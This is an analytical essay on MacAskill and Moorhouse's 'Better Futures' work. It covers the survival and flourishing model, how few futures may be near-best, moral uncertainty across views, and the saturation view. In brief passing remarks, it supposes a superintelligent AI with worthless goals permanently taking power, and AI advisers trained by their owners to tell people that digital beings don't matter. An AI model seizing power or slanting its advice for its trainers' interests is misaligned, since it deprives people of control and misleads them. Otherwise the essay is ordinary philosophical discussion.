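If a future that sounds wonderful is worth less than 0.5, then a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9 and extinction is worth 0, so the gamble's expected value is at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, but they distinguish hoping for such a gamble from choosing it. Someone can think the gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it very wrong to take that risk with other people's lives.

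The scale doesn't work for anyone who agrees with Berlin that some values have no common measure. Others may be too cautious about risk to use it. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* discusses theories on which a person can reasonably turn down a 50% chance of 100 units for a smaller guaranteed amount, even though the gamble has the higher expected value. Someone who chooses this way isn't trying to maximise expected value, so she can't use S × F to decide what to do.

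The scale also depends on what we believe is possible. Suppose a woman expects a future worth 10 units and thinks a best feasible future would be worth 100, so F is 0.1. She then learns that other star systems are unreachable and lowers these estimates to 5 and 10 units respectively. F has risen to 0.5, although the value she expects has halved. MacAskill avoids this problem by keeping the original best feasible future as the standard when he compares estimates of F before and after an action.

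### What counts as surviving

We fail to survive, in MacAskill's sense, if by 2100 something has practically guaranteed that the future's value will be within 0.001 of 0. Extinction would normally guarantee this. A superintelligent AI with worthless goals would too if it permanently took power from us, even if it left people alive, as MacAskill explains in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the EA Forum post that introduced the series.

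However, if the AI's goals happened to produce a future worth 0.02, its takeover would count as survival with a low F. MacAskill admits this is unintuitive. He considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but found the line too blurry. He also thinks some people should try to improve the futures in which humans lose control, which makes sense only if those futures can differ in value.

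Human extinction doesn't always count as a failure to survive. If a pandemic killed all humans but spared other animals, a species descended from them might develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Forethought thinks this is more likely than not, which makes S higher than the probability that humans survive.

Survival includes futures full of suffering. A galaxy run like Oceania would be worth much less than 0, so it would lower F without changing S. Bostrom and Ord would call such a future an existential catastrophe. The model assumes that F is positive overall. If terrible futures outweighed good ones, F would be negative, and raising S would make our prospects worse. In the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader argues that survival could be bad if it led to vast numbers of suffering digital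 minds. MacAskill replies that this concern partly motivated his work on Flourishing.

Because F is an average, it is 0.1 if we are certain to get a future worth 0.1, but also if we have a 10% chance of a best feasible future and otherwise get almost nothing. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) uses a model close to the second case, with a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of one worth 1% as much. Someone who accepts that model will look for what determines which of the two futures we get, while someone who expects 0.1 for certain will look for ways to improve a fairly predictable future.

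### How much room there is for improvement

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 as his main example, which gives the future an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. He says these figures are close to his own views, and he and Moorhouse defend the low value of F in later essays.

If we made survival certain, the expected value would rise to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. If we instead made every future in which we survive a best feasible one, it would rise to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as making survival certain.

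The ratio is also 36 if we close only 1% of each gap, by raising S from 0.8 to 0.802 or F from 0.1 to 0.109. If we instead raise each by one percentage point, the ratio is 8, because raising S to 0.81 adds 0.001 and raising F to 0.11 adds 0.008. The first ratio is higher because F can rise by 90 percentage points and S by only 20.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio | Ratio for one percentage point of each |
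|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |

Forethought settles on a ratio of roughly 100. F has more room for improvement than S whenever F is lower. If F were 0.9 and S were 0.8, perfect survival would add 0.18 and perfect flourishing only 0.08, so survival would be the larger problem.

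### How much good extra effort would do

A ratio of 36 compares the benefits of solving each problem completely, so it doesn't show what a million dollars or a year of work would achieve. Curing ageing would save far more lives than curing one rare infection, but a doctor who has a vaccine for the infection may do more good by vaccinating people than by working on ageing. Forethought therefore also asks how neglected each problem is and how tractable, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring.

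Forethought expects people to neglect Flourishing more than survival because most of us badly want not to die. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million. By that measure, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, or over $1 trillion in total. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but it thinks clear evidence of danger would prompt some of that spending. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about how our descendants will use distant star systems. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, though it acknowledges that many people already work on some parts of it, such as preventing autocracy.

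MacAskill adds that existential risk can be high only if many people fail badly at pursuing their own interests. One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objects that if one company refuses to build dangerous AI, its rivals may build it anyway, so each company might take a risk that all of them would like to avoid. MacAskill finds this plausible, though he somewhat disagrees. If the reader is right, people's desire to live may not protect them, and survival could stay neglected even after everyone understands the danger.

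The lack of demand for Flourishing also makes it harder to improve. It may be easier to show people that a danger they already fear is real than to make them care about something new. Some people will also resist. If digital minds deserved legal rights, for example, the people who profited from owning them might oppose those rights. A single country or foundation can reduce the risk from pandemics by stockpiling protective equipment, but rules about digital minds or outer space may need international agreement. AI safety and AI governance also took many years to develop as fields, and Forethought thinks we might have superintelligence before research on Flourishing produces anything useful.

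It can be hard even to tell which changes would be improvements. Another reader points out that legal rights might protect digital minds from harm but also let them outvote us almost immediately. The same reader says that preventing extinction often looks like one of the more reliable ways to get a flourishing future.

However, Forethought recalls that ten years ago there was almost nowhere to work on the risk of an AI takeover, and that MacAskill and his co-author Philip Trammell were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Researchers and new organisations have since given people useful things to do. Forethought hopes the same will happen with Flourishing, and suggests starting with small versions of later problems. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for other star systems.

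Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving, which roughly offsets its greater neglectedness. If the estimates are taken literally, extra work on Flourishing is still about 100 times as valuable as extra work on Surviving, because of the difference in scale. MacAskill claims only that the two have similar priority, because he is so unsure about tractability. His caution seems right, since nobody has much evidence about how to change the value of the far future. If Forethought has overestimated the tractability of Flourishing by a factor of 100, extra work on either would be about equally valuable.

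### Are S and F independent?

Forethought warns that raising S while leaving F alone may achieve less than we might expect from the model, because the worlds we save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises from 50% to 95%. The future we saved is therefore worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% we might have expected.

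The formula still holds in this example because F is defined as an average over the worlds that survive. But multiplying a small increase in S by F overstates the benefit, since the extra survivors mostly live in the badly run world.

One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* thinks the connection may run the other way, with safer worlds having worse futures. Competition between scientists, companies and countries has been one of the main sources of progress, but it also makes AI more dangerous. A world under one all-powerful government might be safer and have a worse future. If we swap the values of F in the example, so that the dangerous world has the 19%, the future we save is worth about 18% on average, and preventing a catastrophe is nearly twice as valuable as it first seemed.

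MacAskill replies that competition worked well in the past partly because it produced scientific and economic growth. He doesn't expect growth to distinguish good societies from bad ones once very advanced AI arrives. He is torn about how much power to centralise, and says this argument deserves more discussion. Until someone settles it, we don't know whether the connection between S and F strengthens or weakens his case.

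### Later risks and higher estimates of danger

Several readers object that surviving this century isn't enough, because we also need what Ord calls existential security. MacAskill answers that later risk reduces the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If we had only a 50% chance of surviving after 2100, the two gains in his main example would fall from 0.02 and 0.72 to 0.01 and 0.36, and the second would still be 36 times the first.

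This answer assumes we can't change the later risk. If we can, reducing it becomes a third problem to compare with the other two. With a 50% chance of later survival, making it certain would add 0.04, much less than the 0.36 from perfect flourishing. But if the chance were 5%, making it certain would add 0.076, more than the 0.036 from perfect flourishing. Someone who shares Schwitzgebel's doubts about lasting security should therefore think later survival has the most room for improvement.

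MacAskill quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks we have a better than even chance of reaching a very safe and stable state if we get through the next few centuries. MacAskill also suggests that efforts to reduce later risk, such as making human decisions wiser, would look more like work on Flourishing. One reader gives the counterexample of settling other planets, which could protect us from extinction without making anyone wiser.

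Others think MacAskill is too optimistic about this century. His post cites estimates of about 1% and 4% for extinction and Ord's one in six for all existential risks. A reader who works on AI alignment replies that people who study that problem closely almost always put the danger far above 10%. Another reader points out that pessimists are more likely to enter the field.

Higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe weaken MacAskill's argument but don't automatically reverse it. With F at 0.1, perfect flourishing adds 36 times as much as perfect survival if S is 0.8, nine times as much if S is 0.5, and 2.25 times as much if S is 0.2. The two are equal when S is also 0.1, a 90% risk of catastrophe. But priority also depends on how easy each is to improve, so someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks survival is twenty times easier to improve than flourishing should work on survival.

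### A wonderful world that scores near zero

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. MacAskill thinks this world might be much closer in value to the present than to a best feasible future. He compares it to Cockaigne, the imaginary land of plenty in medieval stories. Medieval peasants might think today's rich countries were Cockaigne, but we know these countries are far from perfect.

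In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse concedes that measuring futures as fractions of the best one can be misleading. He writes that a future worth 0.00001 on this scale could be far better than today's world, with real joy, freedom and discoveries, even though the number makes it sound barren.

MacAskill's definition of Surviving makes this problem worse. If people permanently settled this century for a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people, worth 0.00001, that outcome would count as a failure to survive, as a dead planet would, because its value is within 0.001 of 0.

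MacAskill can reply that we need fractions to choose between actions. If we could turn that utopia into a future worth 0.1, it would be a terrible mistake to stop because everyone was already happy. This is a good reason to measure the expected value of the future, but not to call it "Flourishing". We don't usually say that a woman with good friends and work she loves is failing to flourish because a one-in-10,000 stroke of luck would have made her life a thousand times better. Greaves preferred "expected value" to "potential" because it was clearer, and "expected value if we survive" would likewise be clearer than "Flourishing".

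F can also change without anyone's life going better or worse. If governments signed a treaty today that made a good distant future more likely, F would rise immediately. Conversely, lives can improve with no known effect on F. One reader asked MacAskill why his recommendations look so different from ordinary work on global health and animal welfare, which also tries to improve the future. Another reader answered that nobody knows how saving lives today will affect the very distant future. A vaccine could therefore help a million children flourish without changing F, as far as anyone can tell.

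## 2025–2026: how small the target may be

MacAskill's case for working on Flourishing relies on his estimate that F is around 0.1. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill defend an estimate that low by arguing that very few futures come close to the best one. They compare humanity to a crew sailing for an uninhabited island. The crew's chances of reaching the island depend on its size and on how well they steer, and the essay covers only the size. They ask what share of the futures in which we survive would be mostly great if people tried no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcome.

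### Mistakes we may be making now

The essay starts from the present and borrows an idea from the philosopher Evan Williams, who argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it.

He argues, partly from history, that our society probably does terrible things it thinks acceptable, since most others did. Stafforini's *quotes moral uncertainty* reproduces a passage about the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they, unlike the barbarians, had abolished human sacrifice. They had made real progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves, and had no idea how much progress remained.

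Williams also argues that there are so many ways to be horribly wrong that we have probably not avoided them all. If we suspect twenty of our practices and give each an independent 5% chance of being an atrocity, the chance that at least one of them is an atrocity is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. He thinks a catastrophe would be likely even in a society organised exactly as the reader would like.

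This argument is weaker if the possible mistakes have a common source. If all twenty practices would be atrocities only if animals matter as much as people do, and the chance of that is 5%, then the chance of at least one atrocity is also 5%. Our possible mistakes probably have several sources, so a figure in between seems more reasonable. Williams concludes, sensibly in either case, that we should treat intellectual progress as urgent, save resources and stay flexible, so that we can change our practices quickly when we discover what is wrong with them.

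MacAskill and Moorhouse use "moral catastrophe" differently, to mean a large loss of value, whether or not anyone is to blame. They list moral views on which one is happening today. For an opponent of abortion, it is the more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. For someone who cares equally about people everywhere, it is the deaths of millions of children from diseases that are easy to prevent. Their own example is farming, which gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives every year. They think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being, so the world may be no better now than it was centuries ago.

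These views contradict one another, but if any of them is right, the world has lost much of the value it could have had. The list leaves out people who are fairly content with modern life and think its remaining problems come from poverty and disease. They might expect a rich and free society to become mostly great without any special effort.

### One mistake in a wonderful world

Moorhouse and MacAskill call this outlook "easygoing liberalism", and they designed the common-sense utopia to appeal to people who hold it. Its hundred billion inhabitants are happy and free, and they can choose among many cultures and groups. Science advances without endangering anyone, people bargain instead of going to war, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. An easygoing liberal would call this future at least mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill then look for mistakes that could remove most of its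 value without making anyone there unhappy.

The population may be far too small. If the total view is right, a galaxy full of people with lives this good would be billions of times better than a single solar system of them, and we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. But the existing inhabitants would gain nothing from the extra people, so they would have little reason to notice that their population was too small.

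They might also choose the wrong length of life. Suppose a life a hundred times as long is only ten times as good for the person who lives it. On the total view, a hundred lives of a century each would then have ten times the value of one life of ten thousand years. A society that abolished death and stopped having children could therefore lose most of the available value, even though its members would be delighted with the result.

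The inhabitants would have to decide what to do about digital beings, who might greatly outnumber them. If people could own these beings like software, the beings might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffered. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work, and switching them off might count as killing them. But letting them outvote humans would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. People who profited from owning digital beings might train their AI advisers to say that such beings don't matter.

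A mistaken theory of well-being could be just as harmful once people can design new kinds of minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the main theories agree today because philosophers built them to fit the same familiar cases. Theories that agree on those cases can still disagree widely about new kinds of minds, so we can't use their agreement to decide which of them to trust about such minds.

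Even a division of space that looks fair could go wrong. If the first people to arrive could keep what they found, a few determined groups might own nearly everything. If everyone received an equal share and could hardly trade, much of it might go to people who wasted it or used it to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe as a nature reserve, which would be an enormous waste to someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than bare rock.

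A society might also make the mistake of banning the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or of using up its resources too early. If people valued each year 2% less than the one before, they would give up one unit of value in every year from 500 years' time onwards to gain one extra unit next year. A society that worried too much about such mistakes could become so intrusive and cautious that it prevented progress, which would be another mistake.

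These examples show only that the common-sense utopia would fall short if certain theories were true. An easygoing liberal can reject those theories, but she can't be certain that every one of them is false. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that for many of these questions, no answer is safe on all reasonable views.

They also suspect that good futures look closer than they are because of something like the hedonic treadmill, our tendency to get used to improvements and want more. If we reached the common-sense utopia, we might soon see much room for improvement. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about how valuable the utopia would be. People who recover from a long illness soon take their health for granted, but that doesn't mean health is less valuable than they had hoped.

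### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one mistake could do so much damage because the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, almost entirely because of the 0.03.

In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future scores 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.477. They use this last figure as the value of a best feasible future, so a mostly-great future must score at least half of that, or about 0.239.

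The chance that five such factors multiply to at least *v* is

1 − *v*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = −ln *v*.

For *v* = 0.239, *L* is about 1.43 and the chance is about 1.6%. Elsewhere the essay defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile. By that definition, it would score about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures would be mostly great.

The result depends heavily on how the factors combine. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the five factors and the 99.9th percentile fixed.

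| Assumption | Average future | Best feasible future | Share that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Perfectly correlated factors, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Independent factors that never fall below 0.5, multiplied | 0.24 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Independent factors, averaged | 0.5 | 0.87 | 69% |

If the factors are perfectly correlated, a future that does well on one does equally well on all. The real correlation is surely weaker, but a society that reasons well and treats minorities fairly might get several of these questions right. Correlation could also come from a shared mistake, such as indifference to anyone who isn't human.

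Setting a minimum of 0.5 for each factor means that no single mistake can destroy more than half of the value. This seems right for some factors, though not for consciousness. For example, a future of happy and free people who are rather alike might still be worth a good deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to the life of a person for whom everything is going well except that she has severe depression or chronic pain. Her life may be closer to an ordinary one than to the best one. Many people would agree about severe depression, but it is harder to believe that she would be almost as badly off if her only problem were a dull job.

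The model puts F at 0.03 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.06, which is not far from MacAskill's 0.1. But this doesn't confirm his estimate, because nobody has measured any of the factors, and different assumptions could give a much higher figure.

The model also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to bring about a flourishing future. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their next essay that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. A small target makes success unlikely only if people aren't aiming at it or can't tell where it is.

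### Which moral views are fussy

To compare moral views, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view fussy if few futures come close to the best one by its standards, for instance if fewer than 1% would be mostly great without deliberate steering. They call a view easygoing if many futures come close. The toy model is fussy with the 99.99th percentile and narrowly fails to be fussy with the 99.9th.

Linear views are fussy. On these views, the most value we could create is proportional to the resources we control, as it roughly is for a total utilitarian. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because it would leave all the other galaxies unused.

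Using every galaxy might not be enough either, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. If there were 1,000 ways to use a star, one worth 100 and the rest worth 1 each, a civilisation that divided its stars equally among them would average about 1.1 per star, or 1.1% of the maximum. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were exaggerating, but they take the remarks as a sign of how good experiences can get. They also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence at best, since intensity is not the same as value and people may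 misremember extreme moments.

Linear views favour a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our own solar system. Someone who finds this absurd may prefer a bounded view, on which value can approach a maximum but never pass it.

The effect of a maximum depends on what it applies to. Suppose it applies to the whole universe, and the universe's value is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the amount of good it contains. In an empty universe, the first unit of good adds 0.5 and the second adds only 0.17. If alien civilisations have already produced 1,000 units, our second unit adds 99.8% as much as our first. The universe is probably so large that we could make only a small difference to it, so in practice this view would evaluate our choices as a linear view does, and it would be just as fussy. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*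 argues more generally that many views which don't simply add up well-being come to agree, in certain circumstances, with views that do.

One could avoid this by applying the maximum only to humanity's contribution. If the maximum is low enough, a modest civilisation could get close to it. Such a view still has to combine good things with bad ones, which it can do in two ways. Suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), and *x* units of bad are equally bad. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad.

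| Future | Goods and bads counted separately | Goods and bads counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 9 net units, worth 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.83 | 5 net units, worth 0.83 |

The smaller future without anything bad is better if we count good and bad things separately, but the larger future is better if we count them jointly, because its good things then cancel the bad ones before we apply the curve.

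Separate counting is very sensitive to bad things. Suppose the common-sense utopia is worth half the maximum, and humanity spreads to all 10<sup>22</sup> stars it could reach. If one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of what it creates is bad, that amounts to a solar system of misery, which subtracts half the maximum. The good things were already close to their limit and can't make up for the loss, so this future is not mostly great.

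Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate counting is fussy. One could also conclude that it is wrong, since few people would think one miserable solar system cancels half the value of 10<sup>22</sup> wonderful ones.

Joint counting tolerates some bad things, and it is the only kind of view in their survey that is easygoing. They think it has serious problems. For example, on this view, if a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to balance them, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would take it from no better than extinction to mostly great.

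Anyone who judges plans only by humanity's contribution can also prefer a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Plan A adds 5 in both cases, for a total of 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, for a total of 16 or 6. Plan B is better because its lower and higher totals are each one unit above Plan A's and just as likely. But on the curve above, humanity's contribution is worth 0.83 under Plan A and only about 0.07 under Plan B.

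If the value of the future has an upper limit but no lower limit, extinction can start to look attractive. Suppose the best future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a very bad future is worth −10,000. A 0.01% chance of the very bad future then outweighs a 99.99% chance of the best one.

These are good reasons to doubt joint counting. But on Moorhouse and MacAskill's linear views, a gamble with a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a wonderful world, which seems no easier to accept than joint counting's implication that a single solar system can tip the balance. They don't say that anyone should take the gamble, but they admit that even the comparison seems wrong. Their survey shows that easygoing liberalism is hard to turn into a precise theory, but this counts less against it than they suggest, because every precise theory in the survey has some implausible result.

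### How much each theory has at stake

Most of us are unsure which moral view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives each of three utilitarian views a one-third chance of being right.

| Future | No bounds | Maximum only | Maximum and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

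If she averages each row, the common-sense utopia is worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, so it counts as mostly great. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which none of the views implies. The numbers within a view are meaningful only relative to one another, so we could multiply a whole column by 10,000 without changing which choices are best on that view.

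The view with no bounds and the view with only a maximum both simply add up bad things, so it is natural to suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. For that to hold, we have to multiply the first column by 10,000. Good futures presumably have the same value on the two views with a maximum, so we can leave their columns unchanged. The best feasible future is now worth 10,000 on the view with no bounds and 1 on each of the others, an average of 3,334. The common-sense utopia averages about 0.87, less than 0.03% of the best.

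The change of scale can reverse a decision. Suppose a safety-focused plan has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If we score the dystopia as the worst feasible future, the original table gives the safety-focused plan an average of 0.53 and the upside-focused plan about −333. After we multiply the first column, the averages are about 167 for the safety-focused plan and 1,667 for the upside-focused plan.

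Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the original scale because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who always set the best feasible future at 1 would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in any choice whose effects she already knew. It would be strange to ignore a moral view because astronomers had found that the universe was larger.

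They think a statistical method is more plausible. It adjusts each view's scale so that a typical variation in outcomes matters equally on all of them. The safe plan is slightly ahead of the other by this method. Both this method and the pairwise comparison give the unbounded view more influence over good futures than the original scale does, so they make an uncertain person fussier.

That influence can become excessive. On the pairwise scale, someone who gave the unbounded view only a 1% chance would still value the common-sense utopia at less than 1% of the best feasible future, because 1% of 10,000 is 100. Most of her decisions would then follow a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one possible solution. On an unbounded view, the worlds that matter most are those where people can create the most value, perhaps an infinite amount, so the view might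 be given less influence in our world in exchange for more in those. They describe comparisons between theories as very thorny and don't claim to have settled them.

### Futures that we can't rank

The whole survey assumes that for any two futures, or gambles between futures, either one is better or the two are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "very substantive assumption", and Berlin would have rejected it.

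In population ethics, for example, Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* discusses views with a critical range instead of a single critical level. An extra life above the range makes a population better, but an extra life inside it makes the population neither better nor worse nor equally good. Suppose the range runs from 1 to 5. If someone added a trillion digital minds at level 3 to the common-sense utopia, we couldn't rank the new future against the old one. So the utopia wouldn't be worse for lacking those minds, but it would be worse than a future that added a trillion minds at level 8.

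On a view like this, the question of what share of futures reach half the value of the best may have no answer. Many different futures might each have no better alternative available. That would make the target larger in one sense, though some of those futures might also not be better than a much less ambitious one.

Others will object to measuring value with gambles. A woman might think the best feasible future contains a thousand times as much joy and knowledge as the common-sense utopia, but also think that a guaranteed utopia is better than any gamble between that future and extinction with less than a 95% chance of the best future. On the 0-to-1 scale, her utopia is worth 0.95, which counts as near-best, so her view looks easygoing even though she thinks the best future has vastly more of what matters. The score combines her opinion of the two futures with her attitude to risk. Moorhouse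 and MacAskill can fairly reply that a scale for choosing between risky strategies needs to do this, but we shouldn't read a score of 0.95 as meaning that hardly anything is missing.

### The saturation view

In April 2026 MacAskill published a draft of a bounded view he had developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) starts from the "monoculture problem". On most theories of population ethics, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find the mind that turns them into well-being most efficiently and copy it as often as possible. Yudkowsky had described a future like this to show what a mind without boredom might do.

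The problem follows from two principles that most theories accept. The first is that a world improves if some people gain and nobody loses. The second is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being. Suppose that in one world, Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives, while in another, Homogeneity, the same number of people all live exactly the life of the best-off person in Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to that person's level of well-being would improve it, by the first principle, and make it as good as Homogeneity, by the second. If both principles hold, Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety.

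MacAskill thinks this is the wrong answer. Given an extremely long life, most of us would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored. He argues that if variety has value within a life, it probably has some value across lives. He adds that the first person to reach the South Pole seems to have achieved something more valuable than the thousandth.

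On the saturation view, every possible experience has a place on a map, with similar experiences close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place and in the area around it. The more value an area already has, the less each further experience there adds, and no area can exceed a maximum. The value of a world is the total value from its good experiences minus a similar total for its bad ones.

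A toy version of the theory uses a grid of nine squares, and the brightness of a square is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the well-being that reaches it. An experience in a corner spreads its well-being equally over four squares, so one with a well-being of 4 gives each square 1 unit and a brightness of 0.5, for a total brightness of 2. Adding an exact copy raises the total to 2.67. If the second experience is in the opposite corner instead, the two overlap only in the middle square and the total is 3.67. In the full theory, the value of each added copy would fall much more slowly, and two identical blissful lives would be worth nearly twice as much as one. The loss would become large only with enormous numbers of near-copies.

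The maximum also limits which gambles are worth taking. A guaranteed outcome worth half of the greatest possible value is better than any gamble that has less than a 50% chance of success and yields nothing otherwise. Forethought adds that barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the map, so the view avoids the repugnant conclusion.

In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill argues that if the view is roughly right, a near-best future is very hard to reach. Even a civilisation of joyful and highly varied human beings could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would contain no alien or artificial forms of life. If experiences like ours cover 1% of the map, and every area has the same maximum value, filling our part completely would be worth at most 1% of the total.

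Even if everyone in the common-sense utopia were free to look for the best life and good at finding it, they might all choose much the same one. Most of the variety would then be lost, even though each person had chosen well. MacAskill compares variety to a public good, which everyone may want but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. People who valued it would need to agree to live differently from one another.

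Some readers don't share the preference for Variety. As a compromise, another reader suggests that if friendship is part of well-being and you can't have much of a friendship with your own clone, we would have to copy whole communities instead of single minds. A universe full of copies of an improved Earth seems much less objectionable than one full of copies of one person. It would still be repetitive on the largest scale, but it may satisfy much of the intuition behind Variety without a new theory.

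The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this and points out that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must sometimes accept such changes too. The view can also favour inequality. Among a billion people with similar, fairly good lives, it might be better to give extra resources to one person who would use them to live very differently than to share them out. This is one reason MacAskill prefers to put experiences on the map instead of whole lives. Mapping whole lives would mean helping eccentric people before ordinary people who were worse off.

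The map is a weak point. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* observes that MacAskill fits it to his moral intuitions rather than to independent facts about the world, and places his view in a style of thinking that Popper attacked. MacAskill is open about this, and partly justifies the small area for barely good experiences by saying that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant, so it is no surprise that the theory avoids it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that the theory avoids it. Any moral theory has to rely on intuitions somewhere, but here the size of the target depends on how they shape the map. Someone who gave human experiences half of the map could find a future of varied human lives mostly great.

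MacAskill considers suffering the most serious difficulty. Because bad experiences also saturate, one more torture adds almost nothing to the badness of a world that already contains enough similar ones. The view could therefore allow us to create a huge amount of suffering in order to create one barely good life. He could avoid this by letting the badness of suffering add up without limit, but then preventing a tiny chance of the worst future could matter more than anything else.

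The view also runs into trouble if the universe is infinite and varied enough, because other civilisations may already have filled the whole map, leaving us nothing to add. MacAskill concedes that this may well be our situation. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another good experience would still make a full area very slightly better. But if every area is about equally full, each new experience adds an amount roughly proportional to its well-being, as on other views that are bounded over the whole universe. We would then do best to copy the most efficient experience as many times as possible, which would produce the monoculture that MacAskill designed the view to avoid.

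## 2025–2026: aiming for an intermediate society instead of a final one

If very few futures are mostly great, it seems we will probably not reach one. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he settled on 5–10% after studying them more closely. In that essay, he and Moorhouse consider whether people would deliberately aim for one of these few futures, and whether they would have to agree on which futures those are.

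### Why people may not converge

The simplest hope is that most people with power will work out what makes a future good and then act on it. For Forethought, this requires people who want to do whatever is best. A man who gives to a donkey sanctuary because he loves donkeys will keep giving even if he learns that his money would do more good elsewhere, while someone with this motivation would switch. A surprising number of people who read early drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of developing this motivation under the right conditions.

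People already agree about many moral questions, but some of that agreement comes from pressure to conform. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Most people also haven't reflected much on their values, and their views could diverge if they did, just as two people who walk in any direction from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

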